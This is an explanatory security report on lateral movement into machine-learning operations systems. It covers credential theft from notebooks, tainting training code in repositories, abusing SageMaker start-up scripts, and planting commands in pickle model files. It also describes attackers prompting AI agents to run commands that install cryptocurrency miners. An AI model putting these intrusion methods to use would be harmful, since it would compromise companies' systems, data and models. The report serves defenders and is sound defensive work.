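# How intruders move from compromised systems into machine-learning operations infrastructure

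## Machine-learning operations tools and how intruders move between systems

Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the work of building machine-learning models, putting them into use and keeping them running. Companies do this with specialised systems called MLOps tools, which include web services for writing code, cloud machines for training, databases of past results and catalogues of finished models. Most of these systems have to log in to others, so they hold passwords, keys or tokens. An intruder who controls one company machine, such as an employee's laptop, can collect those credentials and use them to move from one system to the next.

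### The path of a model

Suppose a bank wants a model that spots fraudulent payments. A data scientist begins in a notebook server, a web service for writing code and running it on a remote machine. Jupyter is the best-known example. Its users write a program in blocks, run each block separately and see the result underneath. The service is designed to run whatever code a user types, so an intruder who gets in can run code without exploiting any flaw. The notebook also needs access to the payment records and perhaps some outside services, and the passwords for these are sometimes written in the code. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's guide to attacking and defending training systems, which draws on test intrusions for IBM's clients, lists such credentials among the useful finds in a notebook, along with the addresses of other servers that the notebook uses.

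Training on years of payments usually takes more power than the notebook's own machine has, so the code moves to a training machine. This is typically a cloud server with graphics processors that the bank starts for the job and switches off afterwards. It downloads the training code and data, and often receives its credentials as environment variables (named settings that a program gets when it starts). According to Hawkins, these credentials frequently include the logins for the experiment tracker or for the company's data lakes (large stores of raw data).

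A data scientist will try dozens of settings before one works well, and the experiment tracker records each attempt, or run. MLflow, a popular open-source tracker, keeps the settings and scores in a database, which is a single file on the server by default and PostgreSQL or MySQL in larger installations. Larger files go to the artifact store, often a cloud storage bucket. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that these include model weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), images and data files. When someone deletes a run in the tracker, its files stay in the artifact store until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command, so the bucket may contain models that the team thinks are gone.

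MLflow offers two arrangements for holding the key to that bucket. By default, the tracking server holds it and passes files back and forth, so notebooks and training machines need no storage credentials of their own. However, everyone with access to the tracker can then reach all the artifacts that the server's account can reach. In the alternative arrangement, notebooks and training machines read and write the bucket directly, and each needs a working key. This spares the server a lot of traffic, but the MLflow project acknowledges that it "might not be a good practice for access and security governance". An intruder can download the bank's models with one login to the tracker under the default arrangement, and may need only one compromised notebook under the alternative.

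Once a version performs well enough, the team enters it in the model registry, the catalogue it deploys models from. The registry numbers the versions of each model and links each one to the training run that produced it. It can also attach a movable label to a version. In MLflow's example, the label is "champion", and the production system loads whichever version carries it. With this setup, anyone who can edit the registry can change the model that customers get by moving the label, without logging in to the production system.

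JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a security study of six open-source platforms, distinguishes two forms of deployment. The bank can build the model into an application or run it on an inference server that other programs query over the network. Inference servers often run in containers, packages that hold a program with the libraries it needs and keep it apart from other programs on the same machine. A Kubernetes cluster runs containers in large numbers. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* defines a cluster as a control plane, which manages the cluster, and a set of worker machines. An inference server that fetches its model when it starts needs read access to the registry or the artifact store. If the bank packs the model into the application or the container beforehand, the system that builds the package needs that access instead. Either way, the deployed system receives every payment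 it scores.

Companies can also automate the whole sequence. JFrog describes pipelines that detect new data, train a new model, evaluate it and deploy it if it passes. In such a pipeline, a change to the data or the code can reach production without anyone looking at it.

Applications built on large language models add two more systems. If the bank also wants a chatbot that answers staff questions from internal documents, it will probably use one of these, a vector database. The database stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images, and searches them by similarity. Passages with related meanings have similar embeddings, so the application can find the passages closest to a question and send them to the language model. The database commonly stores the original text alongside the embeddings, which creates a second copy of the documents that the access rules on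 the originals do not protect.

The AI gateway is a proxy between the bank's applications and the companies whose models they use. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 providers. The gateway holds the real provider keys and issues "virtual keys" to users and teams, each with its own budget and list of permitted models. Virtual keys can also give access to tools that AI agents use. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database but stores logged requests and responses there in plain text unless an administrator turns the logging off. The secret used for the encryption is normally an environment variable on the gateway, so an intruder who can read both the database and the gateway's environment can recover the provider keys too.

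### Footholds and lateral movement

The standard vocabulary for intrusions comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. A foothold is the first machine, account or process in an organisation that an intruder controls. MITRE lists targeted phishing and weaknesses in internet-facing web servers among the ways to get one. Some footholds last, for instance when the intruder has a valid account, while others end as soon as someone changes a password.

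Lateral movement means going from one compromised system to others in the same organisation. According to MITRE, intruders often have to explore the network to find their target and then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. They may install their own remote-access software, or log in with genuine credentials and use the tools already on the machines, which is harder to notice.

Most moves require a network path and a working credential. A stolen password for an experiment tracker is useless from a laptop that cannot connect to the tracker, and a connection without a credential gets the intruder only as far as the login page. Segmentation removes the path by dividing the network so that systems can reach only those they need. Besides passwords, intruders steal access tokens, which programs present instead of logging in, and the browser cookies that keep users logged in. A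 stolen cookie gets past some forms of multi-factor authentication because the user has already completed that step.

An intruder doesn't always need a credential, because they may be able to exploit a software flaw in the receiving system instead, and some MLOps tools require no credential in their simplest set-up. The intruder can also do without a direct path to the receiving system by using a technique that MITRE calls "Taint Shared Content". They add malicious code to a file in a shared place, such as a network drive or an internal code repository, and wait for another machine to open it. That machine fetches the file itself, so the intruder only needs permission to write to the shared place. The technique can work with a repository of training code and, depending on the file format, with an artifact store of models.

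### Credentials that belong to programs

Many of the logins along the model's path belong to programs, not people. A workload identity is the account a program uses to act in a cloud or cluster. Kubernetes calls its version a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the cluster by default places an account's credentials inside every Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers. Current versions use a short-lived token that the cluster renews automatically. The default account can do very little, but a training pipeline may need permission to start more Pods or read stored passwords. Administrators then grant its account those rights, and any code running in the Pod can use them. The short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied token, but it hardly hinders an intruder who stays in the Pod and can read each new one.

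On a cloud server, the metadata service does the same job. Programs get the credentials of their workload identity from it through an address inside the machine. Most cloud providers run one, by convention at the same fixed address, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API*. In Amazon's cloud, the credentials are temporary, and new ones appear at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Programmers therefore don't need to write permanent keys into code, which is an improvement on the notebook with a password in it. But an intruder who can run a program on the bank's training machine can request the machine's credentials as any other program can.

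Outsiders cannot reach the metadata service directly, but they can sometimes reach it through server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets them make a server send requests on their behalf. For example, an application might accept the web address of an image and download it. If the application does not check the address, a user can supply an internal one, and the request then comes from inside the network, behind the firewall. MITRE's *CWE-918*, the entry for SSRF in a public list of software weaknesses, marks the flaw as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products. This is a rough grade rather than a measured rate, but it is plausible because such software often fetches images, documents and model files.

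Amazon added a second version of its metadata service in 2019 to counter server-side request forgery (SSRF). A program must first obtain a session token, using a type of web request that an attacker can seldom send through an SSRF flaw, and then include the token in every later request. By default, the reply containing the token also cannot leave the machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* says this version protects against "the vast majority" of SSRF flaws. It does not protect against code already running on the machine, which can request a token normally.

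### Model files that run code

A tainted model is dangerous because of how Python saves objects. A file in Python's built-in format, pickle, is a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out to rebuild the object in memory. Some instructions create a number or add an item to a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments that the file supplies. A model may legitimately need a particular library function to turn stored data back into weights. But the format does not restrict which function the file may name, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*. An attacker can therefore name one that passes commands to the operating system.

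The command runs while the file loads, before anyone requests a prediction, and has the same rights as the program that loads the file. In the bank's case, the inference server loads the fraud model, and that server has its own workload identity and network connections. An intruder who can write to the artifact store can therefore gain control of a production machine.

Weight-only formats avoid the problem by leaving out the instructions, so the loading program has nothing to execute. A file in safetensors, a format that the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, holds the weights and a description of how they are arranged. This protects the machine that loads the file, but an intruder who alters the weights can still change how the model behaves, and the altered file will load without an error.

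Pickle is still in use. Kellas and colleagues examined repositories on Hugging Face's public site with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of them, often next to a safetensors copy. In a count from October 2026, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two samples differ too much to show a decline, though newer models probably do rely on pickle less. Neither figure covers companies' private registries. JFrog also got code to run from a model in H5, a format of the Keras library, so pickle is not the only format with this weakness.

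There are two common ways to use pickle files more safely, and both have gaps. The first is a restricted loader, which permits only a short list of approved functions. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has used one by default since version 2.6. But when Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 contained a model that needed a function not on the list. Some libraries switch the restriction off for that reason. The second is to scan a file before loading it. Hugging Face uses a scanner named PickleScan, which raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models (25%) in a test by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner had a false alarm rate of 0.7% and caught all 92 malicious files. Still, converting models to safetensors, where possible, is safer than scanning them.

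### What intruders want, and the parts a system can play

Some intruders want the model itself. They can copy it to save development costs, or study it for weaknesses. With the bank's fraud model, for example, a criminal could try out invented payments until one passes. Hawkins adds that stolen model files sometimes contain passwords for other systems. An intruder may instead tamper with the model in place, to plant a hidden behaviour or run code on the machines that load it. The training data can be worth more than the model, as it would be for a bank whose data records its customers' payments. Other intruders have no interest in machine learning and want the credentials that these tools hold for the rest of the company, or the graphics processors, which can mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

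In an intrusion, a system can be the entry point, where the intrusion began, a waypoint, which the intruder passed through, or the target, which the intruder was after. If someone steals a data scientist's password by phishing, finds the tracker's login in a notebook and downloads the fraud model from the registry, the data scientist's account is the entry point, the notebook server is a waypoint and the registry is the target. One system can also have two of these roles. If an intruder breaks into a notebook server from the internet and mines cryptocurrency on it, the server is both entry point and target, and there has been no lateral movement. Keeping the server off the internet would have prevented that intrusion, but segmentation inside the company would not have.

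## Why these tools are less protected than other company systems

Many MLOps tools were first built for one researcher or one trusted team, and some still accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. They routinely run their users' code and store logins for other systems. Data scientists may also set them up without telling the security team, though there is little hard evidence on how often this happens.

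Most evidence comes from security companies, which test these tools or scan the internet for them. Their evidence on individual products is good, but it is harder to establish whether a company's MLOps tools are less protected than its other systems, and nobody seems to have measured this directly.

### Flaws by design and flaws by mistake

In its 2024 study of MLOps platforms, JFrog reported more than 20 vulnerabilities to the platforms' developers and divided the weaknesses into two kinds. An inherent weakness comes from a format or process that the technology is built on. The software works as its developers intended, so there is usually no patch, and users are safe only if they know about the danger. Pickle files are the best-known example. An implementation flaw is a mistake or omission by the programmers, and it should get a fix and a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

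JFrog found another inherent weakness in Hugging Face's datasets library, which downloads training data. Some datasets come with a Python script named after their repository, and the library ran that script by default, so someone who only wanted the data could end up running a stranger's code. Developers can't remove an inherent weakness without removing a feature, but they can turn the feature off by default. Hugging Face did this in version 2.20.0, released in mid-2024, which runs the script only if the user explicitly allows it. PyTorch's developers later did something similar with their restricted loader for pickle files.

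JFrog's example of an implementation flaw concerns MLflow "recipes", which are settings files for a series of training steps. The file format is harmless, but MLflow displayed text from recipes without filtering it, so a malicious recipe could run a script in the user's browser. The damage from this kind of attack, called cross-site scripting, is often limited because browsers restrict what a script can do to the rest of the computer.

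The script can do much more damage in a Jupyter notebook because Jupyter does not separate the output of a user's code from the rest of the notebook page. The script can add a block of Python to the notebook and run it, which gives the attacker control of the machine that hosts the notebook server. A patch to MLflow can stop malicious recipes, but the lack of separation is an inherent weakness of Jupyter, so the next flaw of this type would be just as serious. JFrog released a Jupyter add-on that isolates such output. The company also advises treating every cross-site scripting flaw in a machine-learning library as a way to run code.

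### Software for one user or a trusted network

Jupyter's developers originally designed it for one person working on their own computer. Because it runs in a browser, they built it as a web service from the start, and companies now use it as one on internal networks and in the cloud. Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, looked for security problems in the project's history. They collected 40,962 code changes from 156 repositories belonging to three Jupyter organisations on GitHub. A keyword search of the developers' notes narrowed these to 400, and a language model matched 323 of them to known types of weakness. The researchers checked those 323 by hand and kept 62. The true number is probably higher, since developers don't always mention security in their notes.

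Of the 62 changes, 17 involved access control, and the developers often fixed the problem by adding authentication to a part of Jupyter that had none. Another 14 dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send commands to a service where the visitor is logged in. Jiang and colleagues also collected 60 CVE reports on Jupyter from 2015 to 2024, and most of the serious ones involved web or access-control flaws.

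Some changes instead relaxed a protection to make Jupyter easier to use. In 2017, for example, the developers of JupyterHub, which provides notebook servers to groups, suppressed encryption warnings on single-user servers. This is a mild case because only a warning disappeared, and Jiang and colleagues do not count such changes, but they do describe a dilemma. Encryption certificates are awkward to set up, and many people who run Jupyter alone on a laptop don't need them. But if a company copies the same settings to a shared server, an outsider may be able to take over users' sessions.

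Other developers assume that everyone on the network is trustworthy. The maintainers of Ray, which spreads computations over many machines, disputed that its lack of authentication was a vulnerability, because they had told users to run it only in a strictly controlled network. JFrog objects that very few users can provide such a network. Lateral movement makes the assumption even riskier, because an intruder who has compromised a data scientist's laptop is already on the trusted network and has the same access to the tool as the data scientist's colleagues.

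### Missing and optional logins

By default, three of the platforms JFrog examined (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow) let anyone who could connect to them run code through the normal feature for creating a pipeline. The developers expected users to keep the platform on a trusted network or put a separate login system in front of it. JFrog thought neither was very likely, because many users install a platform on the local network and assume it comes with access control.

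These findings date from 2024, and the three projects may have changed since, but the pattern has persisted in newer tools. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in the summer of 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, lists marimo, Flowise, Langflow, Ollama and the vector databases Chroma and Milvus among the tools that ship without authentication.

Some LiteLLM users also never replace the example administrator key in its documentation, so their login is protected by a key that anyone can look up. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that Wiz had found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and that 294 of them accepted the example key. Anyone with that key could get the gateway's provider keys and, in Wiz's tests, could also get into the owner's cloud account.

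Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, checked how often owners leave servers open. It searched the public logs of web encryption certificates for server names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", and found about a million services to scan. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* gives the results for four popular tools.

| Tool | What it does | Servers on the internet | Open without a login | Share |
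|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | runs language models on the owner's machine | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | builds AI workflows | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | builds AI workflows | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | provides a chat page for language models | over 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |

The share of servers without a login varies widely between tools. Wiz lists both Flowise and Langflow as shipping without authentication, yet most of the servers Intruder found running them did have a login. Their owners had presumably added one before putting the server on the internet, or had installed a version that required it. People running Ollama servers had done so less often. Marr thinks the problem with Ollama is growing, since Cisco found only 18% of Ollama servers open in September 2025, but Cisco and Intruder may have looked at different samples.

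Intruder's researchers also read the source code of some projects and tested them in a laboratory. In many, a new installation gave the first visitor immediate access to an account with full control of the application. Others had fixed passwords in their example set-up files or ran with administrator rights on the machine. A user who follows these projects' instructions exactly will end up with an insecure server.

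### Running users' code as a normal function

Unlike an accounting system, an MLOps platform has to run programs that its users upload, because a training script is a program and a deployed model usually needs one to process its inputs. This makes an attack difficult to tell apart from ordinary use.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by the security-testing company Praetorian, describes a test intrusion that took advantage of this. The target was a commercial platform where customers train and deploy models on the provider's machines. The testers started with a free trial account, which anyone could open. They deployed a model that looked legitimate but could fetch code from a web address and run it whenever they sent it a request. This gave them control of the container in which the model ran, where they installed remote-control software. From the container, they could reach the provider's internal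 services and databases.

The platform was the entry point in this test, but a real intruder could also have passed through it to reach the databases. Praetorian does not name the provider, and one test can't show how common the problem is. The set-up failed by letting a customer's container connect to internal databases, which it had no need to do. The provider could hardly have prevented customers from running code, because the platform was meant to let them. Praetorian recommends blocking connections to internal databases by default, with only specific exceptions. The same advice applies to a company's own platform, where the person uploading a model may be an intruder with a data scientist's password.

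Products differ in how well they contain uploaded code. JFrog uploaded malicious models to KServe and Seldon Core, two platforms that serve models to other programs, and its code ran on both. KServe kept each model in a separate Pod, and JFrog could not get from one to another without also exploiting a flaw in the operating system. Seldon Core put all the models in one container, so the malicious model could copy the others or alter their answers. Uploading a new model typically requires fewer rights than editing an existing one, so a shared container could let a user tamper with models they have no right to edit.

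Even a model with weights in a safe format such as safetensors can come with code. Some new designs have components that a settings file can't describe, so their creators supply Python files with the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, analysed around 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five model-sharing platforms. Most of this code is presumably there for good reasons. In the widely used transformers library, the user must turn on a setting before such code can run. The code then runs with the loading program's rights, as code in a pickle file does. Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the permission involves.

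Some AI agents can use a command line, which gives attackers another way to run code. Wiz recorded attacks on such agents by running honeypots for 90 days. These were decoy systems that imitated LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, Chroma, Ollama and other AI services. Attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that would contact a server they controlled. If the server was contacted, they knew the agent could run their commands, and they followed up with malware. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred their content from the commands that ran. In successful attacks, the attackers ultimately installed a cryptocurrency miner.

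LiteLLM had a more conventional flaw in the feature that lets administrators test the gateway's connection to tools for AI agents before saving it. The test ran whatever command the configuration contained, without checking it. Attackers supplied a command that installed a miner and then returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. In June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. In the mining attacks, the AI system was both the entry point and the target, so Wiz's observations show how attackers get in from the internet but provide little evidence about lateral movement.

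### Many credentials in one place

Besides the keys to model providers, an AI gateway can hold database logins and records of users' virtual keys (Microsoft, 2026). Wiz notes that it may also have a workload identity with rights in the company's cloud, as well as connections to internal tools. An intruder who takes over the gateway may therefore be able to reach all of these systems.

Attackers seem to know that these tools are less protected. In some of the attacks on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, since it was not in any file on the disk. Ordinary password-stealing tools would have missed the key, so whoever wrote this one must have studied LiteLLM's code. On decoys that accepted the example key, the attackers asked which model was behind the gateway. Wiz believes this helps them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use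 the model at the owner's expense or move on. On a Langflow decoy, one attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An administrator might not find such a folder suspicious on a server with AI tools.

Workflow tools hold a wider range of credentials. n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks, connects AI models to services such as Slack, Google Drive and company databases, and stores the logins for them. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 113,926 n8n servers online. Censys could read the version number on 89% of them, and 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a version with at least one critical flaw. A server running a flawed version is not always open to attack, because the flaw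 may affect only a feature the owner doesn't use, or exploiting it may require a login.

Keeping credentials together in a gateway gives a company one system to protect and one place to replace the keys after a theft. Without a gateway, the company would have to copy its provider keys into every application, and an intruder could find them in any of those places. But a gateway that holds all the keys needs as much protection as companies give their password stores, and an example key in its settings provides far less.

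### Servers that the security team doesn't know about

A security team can't patch or monitor a server it doesn't know exists. Data scientists can start a notebook or a workflow tool in minutes with a company cloud account, so the official inventory probably misses some of these servers. However, the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the others.

In JFrog's judgement, AI experts are usually not security experts. Marr found servers whose owners clearly believed that only colleagues could reach them. One was a Flowise server that revealed how a company's chatbot service worked and listed its stored credentials, though not the passwords themselves. An owner who wrongly believes this has probably not had the server reviewed, but the security team may have known about it and made the same mistake.

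According to a survey quoted in Wiz's honeypot study, 90% of cloud environments contain AI software that the customer runs, 81% use AI services run by a provider, and 63% contain AI models that the customer hosts. Wiz recommends keeping an inventory in which every AI tool has an owner, monitoring and a security review. This suggests that its customers often lack one, but Wiz also sells a product that compiles such inventories. None of these sources compares companies' official lists of tools with scans of their internal networks, which would be the proper way to measure how many tools are missing from the lists.

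Servers that a company doesn't know about are a greater risk when their software needs frequent updates. Intruder sampled installations of one AI tool, which it does not name, and found that over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, researchers had discovered a new flaw that let outsiders run code, and none of the installations had the patch. Even a well-organised team would have struggled to update its servers overnight, and a server without an owner might stay vulnerable for months.

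### What internet scans can and cannot show

Censys, which scans all public addresses of the older and more common type, IPv4, counted 267,915 servers with exposed AI software in July 2026, 63% more than the 164,088 it had found in October 2025. n8n accounted for over two fifths of the total. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported in September 2026 that researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells a privacy service, had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests). Only 2% of them, roughly 700, had an HTTP authentication gate, which rejects web requests that come without a login.

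Some of the other 98% may still have required a password. Many applications show their login page to any visitor and check the password afterwards, and such a server could easily count as having no gate. Intruder's researchers, for instance, found that only 0.2% of Open WebUI servers lacked a login. For Ollama, they sent the servers a one-word greeting and counted the ones that answered, which is better evidence of open access than the absence of a gate.

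Neither type of scan can reach servers behind a company's firewall, which matter most for lateral movement. The public figures could make those servers seem either more or less protected than they are. Companies that keep their tools off the internet may be more careful, so their internal servers could be better protected than the exposed ones, but people who rely on the firewall may not require a login at all. The public counts may also include students' experiments, hobbyists' home computers and honeypots like those run by Wiz.

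Most of the organisations that publish these figures sell security products or services. Censys and Intruder offer products that find exposed servers, Wiz and JFrog sell security software, and Praetorian sells tests. This gives them a reason to publish the most worrying results, though it doesn't make their counts wrong, and several of them explain their methods. The studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Siddiq and colleagues come mainly from universities and also found insecure defaults, which makes that part of the case more convincing.

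### Comparison with ordinary company software

There appears to be no direct comparison between MLOps tools and other company systems. To make one, researchers would have to examine both in the same companies and count how many of each required a login, had current patches and had a restricted network connection.

JFrog compared MLflow with Jenkins, an older system for building and testing software. Over two years, MLflow had 38 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, far more than Jenkins. JFrog attributes the difference to age, since even the oldest open-source MLOps platforms were only about five years old in 2024. This is plausible, but the number of known flaws also depends on how many people look for them, and new, fashionable products attract researchers. The comparison also includes only one product of each kind and does not cover how companies set them up.

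Marr claims more broadly that the AI systems in Intruder's scan were on average more vulnerable and worse configured than any other software the company had investigated, but he gives no figures for the other software. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Censys figures showing that the number of exposed AI servers grew by 63% in nine months, while the number of exposed industrial control systems, which run machinery such as pumps and power equipment, grew by 4%. This shows how fast people are putting AI software on the internet, but it doesn't show that the servers are poorly protected.

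Some of the causes are not unique to machine learning. Jenkins also runs code that its users supply and holds credentials for the systems where they install their programs. Several MLOps tools differ in that they do these things without requiring a login by default. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some popular MLOps tools are poorly protected unless their owners change the settings. A bank that puts its experiment tracker behind the company login and on a restricted network may well protect it better than an old file server.

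## From an employee's laptop to the model registry: IBM's test intrusions

IBM has given the most detailed public account of how intruders can get from an ordinary employee's computer to a model registry. The company's X-Force Red team breaks into clients' networks at their request, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2025 Brett Hawkins, one of its team leads, published seven attack scenarios against the systems companies use to train models. He writes that he and his colleagues had carried them out for clients.

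IBM's team ran the tests in real companies, so such routes exist outside the laboratory, but the published account doesn't establish how common they are. IBM doesn't say how many clients the team tested, how often an attack failed or how long the clients took to notice. Hawkins doesn't say whether the team completed each scenario from start to finish at a single client. IBM sells these tests, so like other security companies it has a reason to publish its successes.

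Every scenario depends on a valid password, key or token rather than a flaw in the machine-learning tools, so updating those tools would not have stopped the testers. They also didn't need much knowledge of machine learning. In the slides for a conference talk on the scenarios, Hawkins describes himself as an attack specialist and says he is neither a data scientist nor a cloud engineer.

Three of the seven scenarios form two routes that begin with phishing and run through the company's internal systems. These routes show lateral movement most fully. Three other scenarios rely on Amazon keys left in public code, and the last begins with a data scientist who is tricked into approving a login.

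### From a phished employee to the MLflow registry

The testers first gained access by phishing one employee. Hawkins doesn't say what job the employee had, and no later step depended on it. A company that trains only its data scientists to recognise phishing assumes that an intruder will start with them.

The testers then raised their rights in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a company's users and computers, which controls who can log in to which machine. An account with administrator rights in the directory can usually get into nearly all of the machines. Hawkins doesn't explain how the testers raised their rights.

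With their new rights, the testers moved to a data scientist's workstation and took the credentials for Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML), Microsoft's cloud platform for building models. Because the workstation held a working login, even strict rules on the platform could not make it safer than the workstation. Treating a data scientist's computer as an ordinary office machine is therefore a mistake. Hawkins recommends protecting these employees' accounts like those of database administrators.

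The testers logged in to Azure ML as the data scientist and found a Jupyter notebook. The login worked because the stolen credentials were genuine. Hawkins doesn't mention whether the account had multi-factor authentication. If it did, the testers may have been able to get past it with a cookie stolen from the workstation.

The notebook sent the files from its training runs to an MLflow server, and the data scientist had written the MLflow username and password into the code in clear text. That gave the testers a login to a system they had not yet reached. People who write passwords into notebooks probably think their notebooks are private, but anyone with access to the account can read them.

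According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, a program can also log in with a password stored in environment variables or in an unencrypted credentials file. Both options keep the password out of copies of the notebook that people send to colleagues or add to a code repository. But neither would have made much difference here, because an intruder who can run code in the notebook can also read the variables and the file.

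The testers used the stolen password to log in to the MLflow tracking server, which also contains the model registry. They listed the registered models, picked one and downloaded all its files, using functions that MLflow provides for its normal users. Hawkins doesn't say what rights the data scientist's MLflow account had, but it may not have needed any special ones. When an administrator turns on logins in MLflow, every user can by default read every experiment and every registered model. Under that default, an intruder at the bank from the earlier example could copy the fraud model with the password of someone who works on marketing forecasts.

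MLflow's developers have since added finer controls. Version 3.13 let administrators assign permissions through roles, and version 3.17 let them explicitly deny access to a resource, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. Administrators can also divide a server into separate workspaces for different teams. But workspaces are off by default, and without them a new user can still read everything unless an administrator changes the setting.

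The employee's account was the entry point of this intrusion, the workstation and the Azure ML notebook were waypoints, and the registry was the target. Blocking connections from office computers to MLflow would have made the attack harder, but an intruder could still have run the download from the notebook, which needs a connection to MLflow for its normal work. To stop the theft at this point, the company would also have had to limit which models the notebook's account could read.

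### From a token on a file share to a training machine

Another route also starts with a phished employee but does not require administrator rights. The testers searched the company's internal systems and found a user's personal access token for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and managing program code. The token was on a file share, a network folder that many employees can open. Whoever saved it there had assumed that everyone with access was a trustworthy colleague.

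The token gave the testers access to the company's code repositories, which they searched for MLflow project files. These files contain the commands MLflow runs to start training. The testers altered one so that the training machine would connect to them and accept their commands. Hawkins notes that changing any other script in the project would have worked as well.

For this step, the token must have let the testers change code as well as read it. A read-only token would have let them copy the training code and any passwords in it, but not reach the training machine this way. Their change also had to get into the version of the code that the machine used. Many software teams require a second person to approve changes to that version, but Hawkins doesn't say whether this company did. If it didn't, it was relying on nobody but the token's owner being able to use the token.

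The testers then only had to wait for their code to run. According to Hawkins, training systems commonly fetch updated code from the repository and run it automatically, and where they don't, employees fetch the changes themselves. The automation relies on the assumption that code in the company's own repository is safe to run. The testers' code ran on a machine in SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building models, and gave them direct control of that machine. MITRE calls this technique "Taint Shared Content".

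The testers never had to log in to Amazon's cloud. The training machine contacted them, so they did not need to open a connection to it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections would not have stopped this, but limiting which outside addresses the machine could contact might have.

An intruder on the training machine can read the logins in its environment variables and may also find training data and keys to outside services. The testers reached this machine through the repository and went no further. A real intruder could continue, since the machine's credentials may give access to the registry or to the bank's payment records.

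The route through the repository seems easier for an intruder than the one through the notebook. The intruder needs only a token stored where an ordinary employee could find it, not special rights in the company directory or access to a data scientist's computer. A company that closely monitors its data scientists' accounts could still miss the intrusion, because the token may belong to a software developer who never opens the machine-learning platform.

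### Abusing a notebook's start-up settings

SageMaker offers notebook instances, which are cloud machines that run Jupyter. An administrator can attach a script, which Amazon calls a lifecycle configuration, that runs when someone creates or starts the instance. AWS's *Customization of a SageMaker notebook instance using an LCC script* suggests using it to install software packages or set up networking and security, so that users don't have to do this by hand each time.

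In the scenario, the testers found Amazon keys in a client's public GitHub account. The keys let them manage the SageMaker platform. They stopped a notebook instance, attached their own script and restarted the instance, and the script gave them control of it. The testers entered through SageMaker and did not pass through the company's internal network. But an intruder could use the same method with keys from an employee's laptop, in which case SageMaker would be a later step in the intrusion.

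The script runs as root, the most powerful account on the machine. Administrators can turn off root access for a notebook's users, but AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* explains that start-up scripts keep it, so this does not protect the notebook against the attack. The script also has all the permissions of the notebook's workload identity, which SageMaker calls an execution role, so it can read the company's payment data if the role can.

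This can give an intruder rights that the stolen keys did not include. Amazon's cloud has a check, called PassRole, that is supposed to prevent people from giving a machine a more powerful identity, or role, than they are entitled to use. Grzelak's *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles* explains that the check takes place only when someone sets the machine's role. Changing the start-up script later doesn't trigger the check, and the new script runs with the existing role.

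Grzelak is unsure whether to call this a vulnerability and sees it as an unfortunate effect of the platform's design. It resembles the inherent weaknesses that JFrog described. AWS now warns customers that anyone who can change these scripts and manage notebooks can run code with the notebook's role, and advises giving this permission only to trusted administrators.

Hawkins credits the method to Or Azarzar, who described it in 2021 using Amazon's web pages. Hawkins says his own contribution was to automate it in MLOKit, a free tool that IBM publishes to help security teams test their defences. Intruders have to stop the notebook first, so anyone working in it will notice the interruption, though they may well take it for a technical fault.

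### Stealing and replacing a stored model

The testers copied a model from SageMaker using Amazon keys from a client's public account on GitLab, another code-sharing site. The registry, their target, was also the first system they entered. They listed its models and chose one. A SageMaker registry entry points to the training job that produced the model, and the job's files are in S3, Amazon's storage service. The testers followed the entry to the right bucket and downloaded the files.

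An intruder could search the buckets without the registry, but a company may have thousands of files from old experiments, and the registry shows which ones are worth taking. The theft changes nothing in the company's systems, so the company may learn of it only if it records who reads its storage and someone checks those records. IBM has published detection rules for this purpose.

Replacing a model begins with the same download. The testers searched the stolen files for a format that can run code when loaded and found a pickle file. They added a command to it, repackaged the files and uploaded them to their original location. When the client next deployed the model, the command ran and gave the testers control of the machine serving it.

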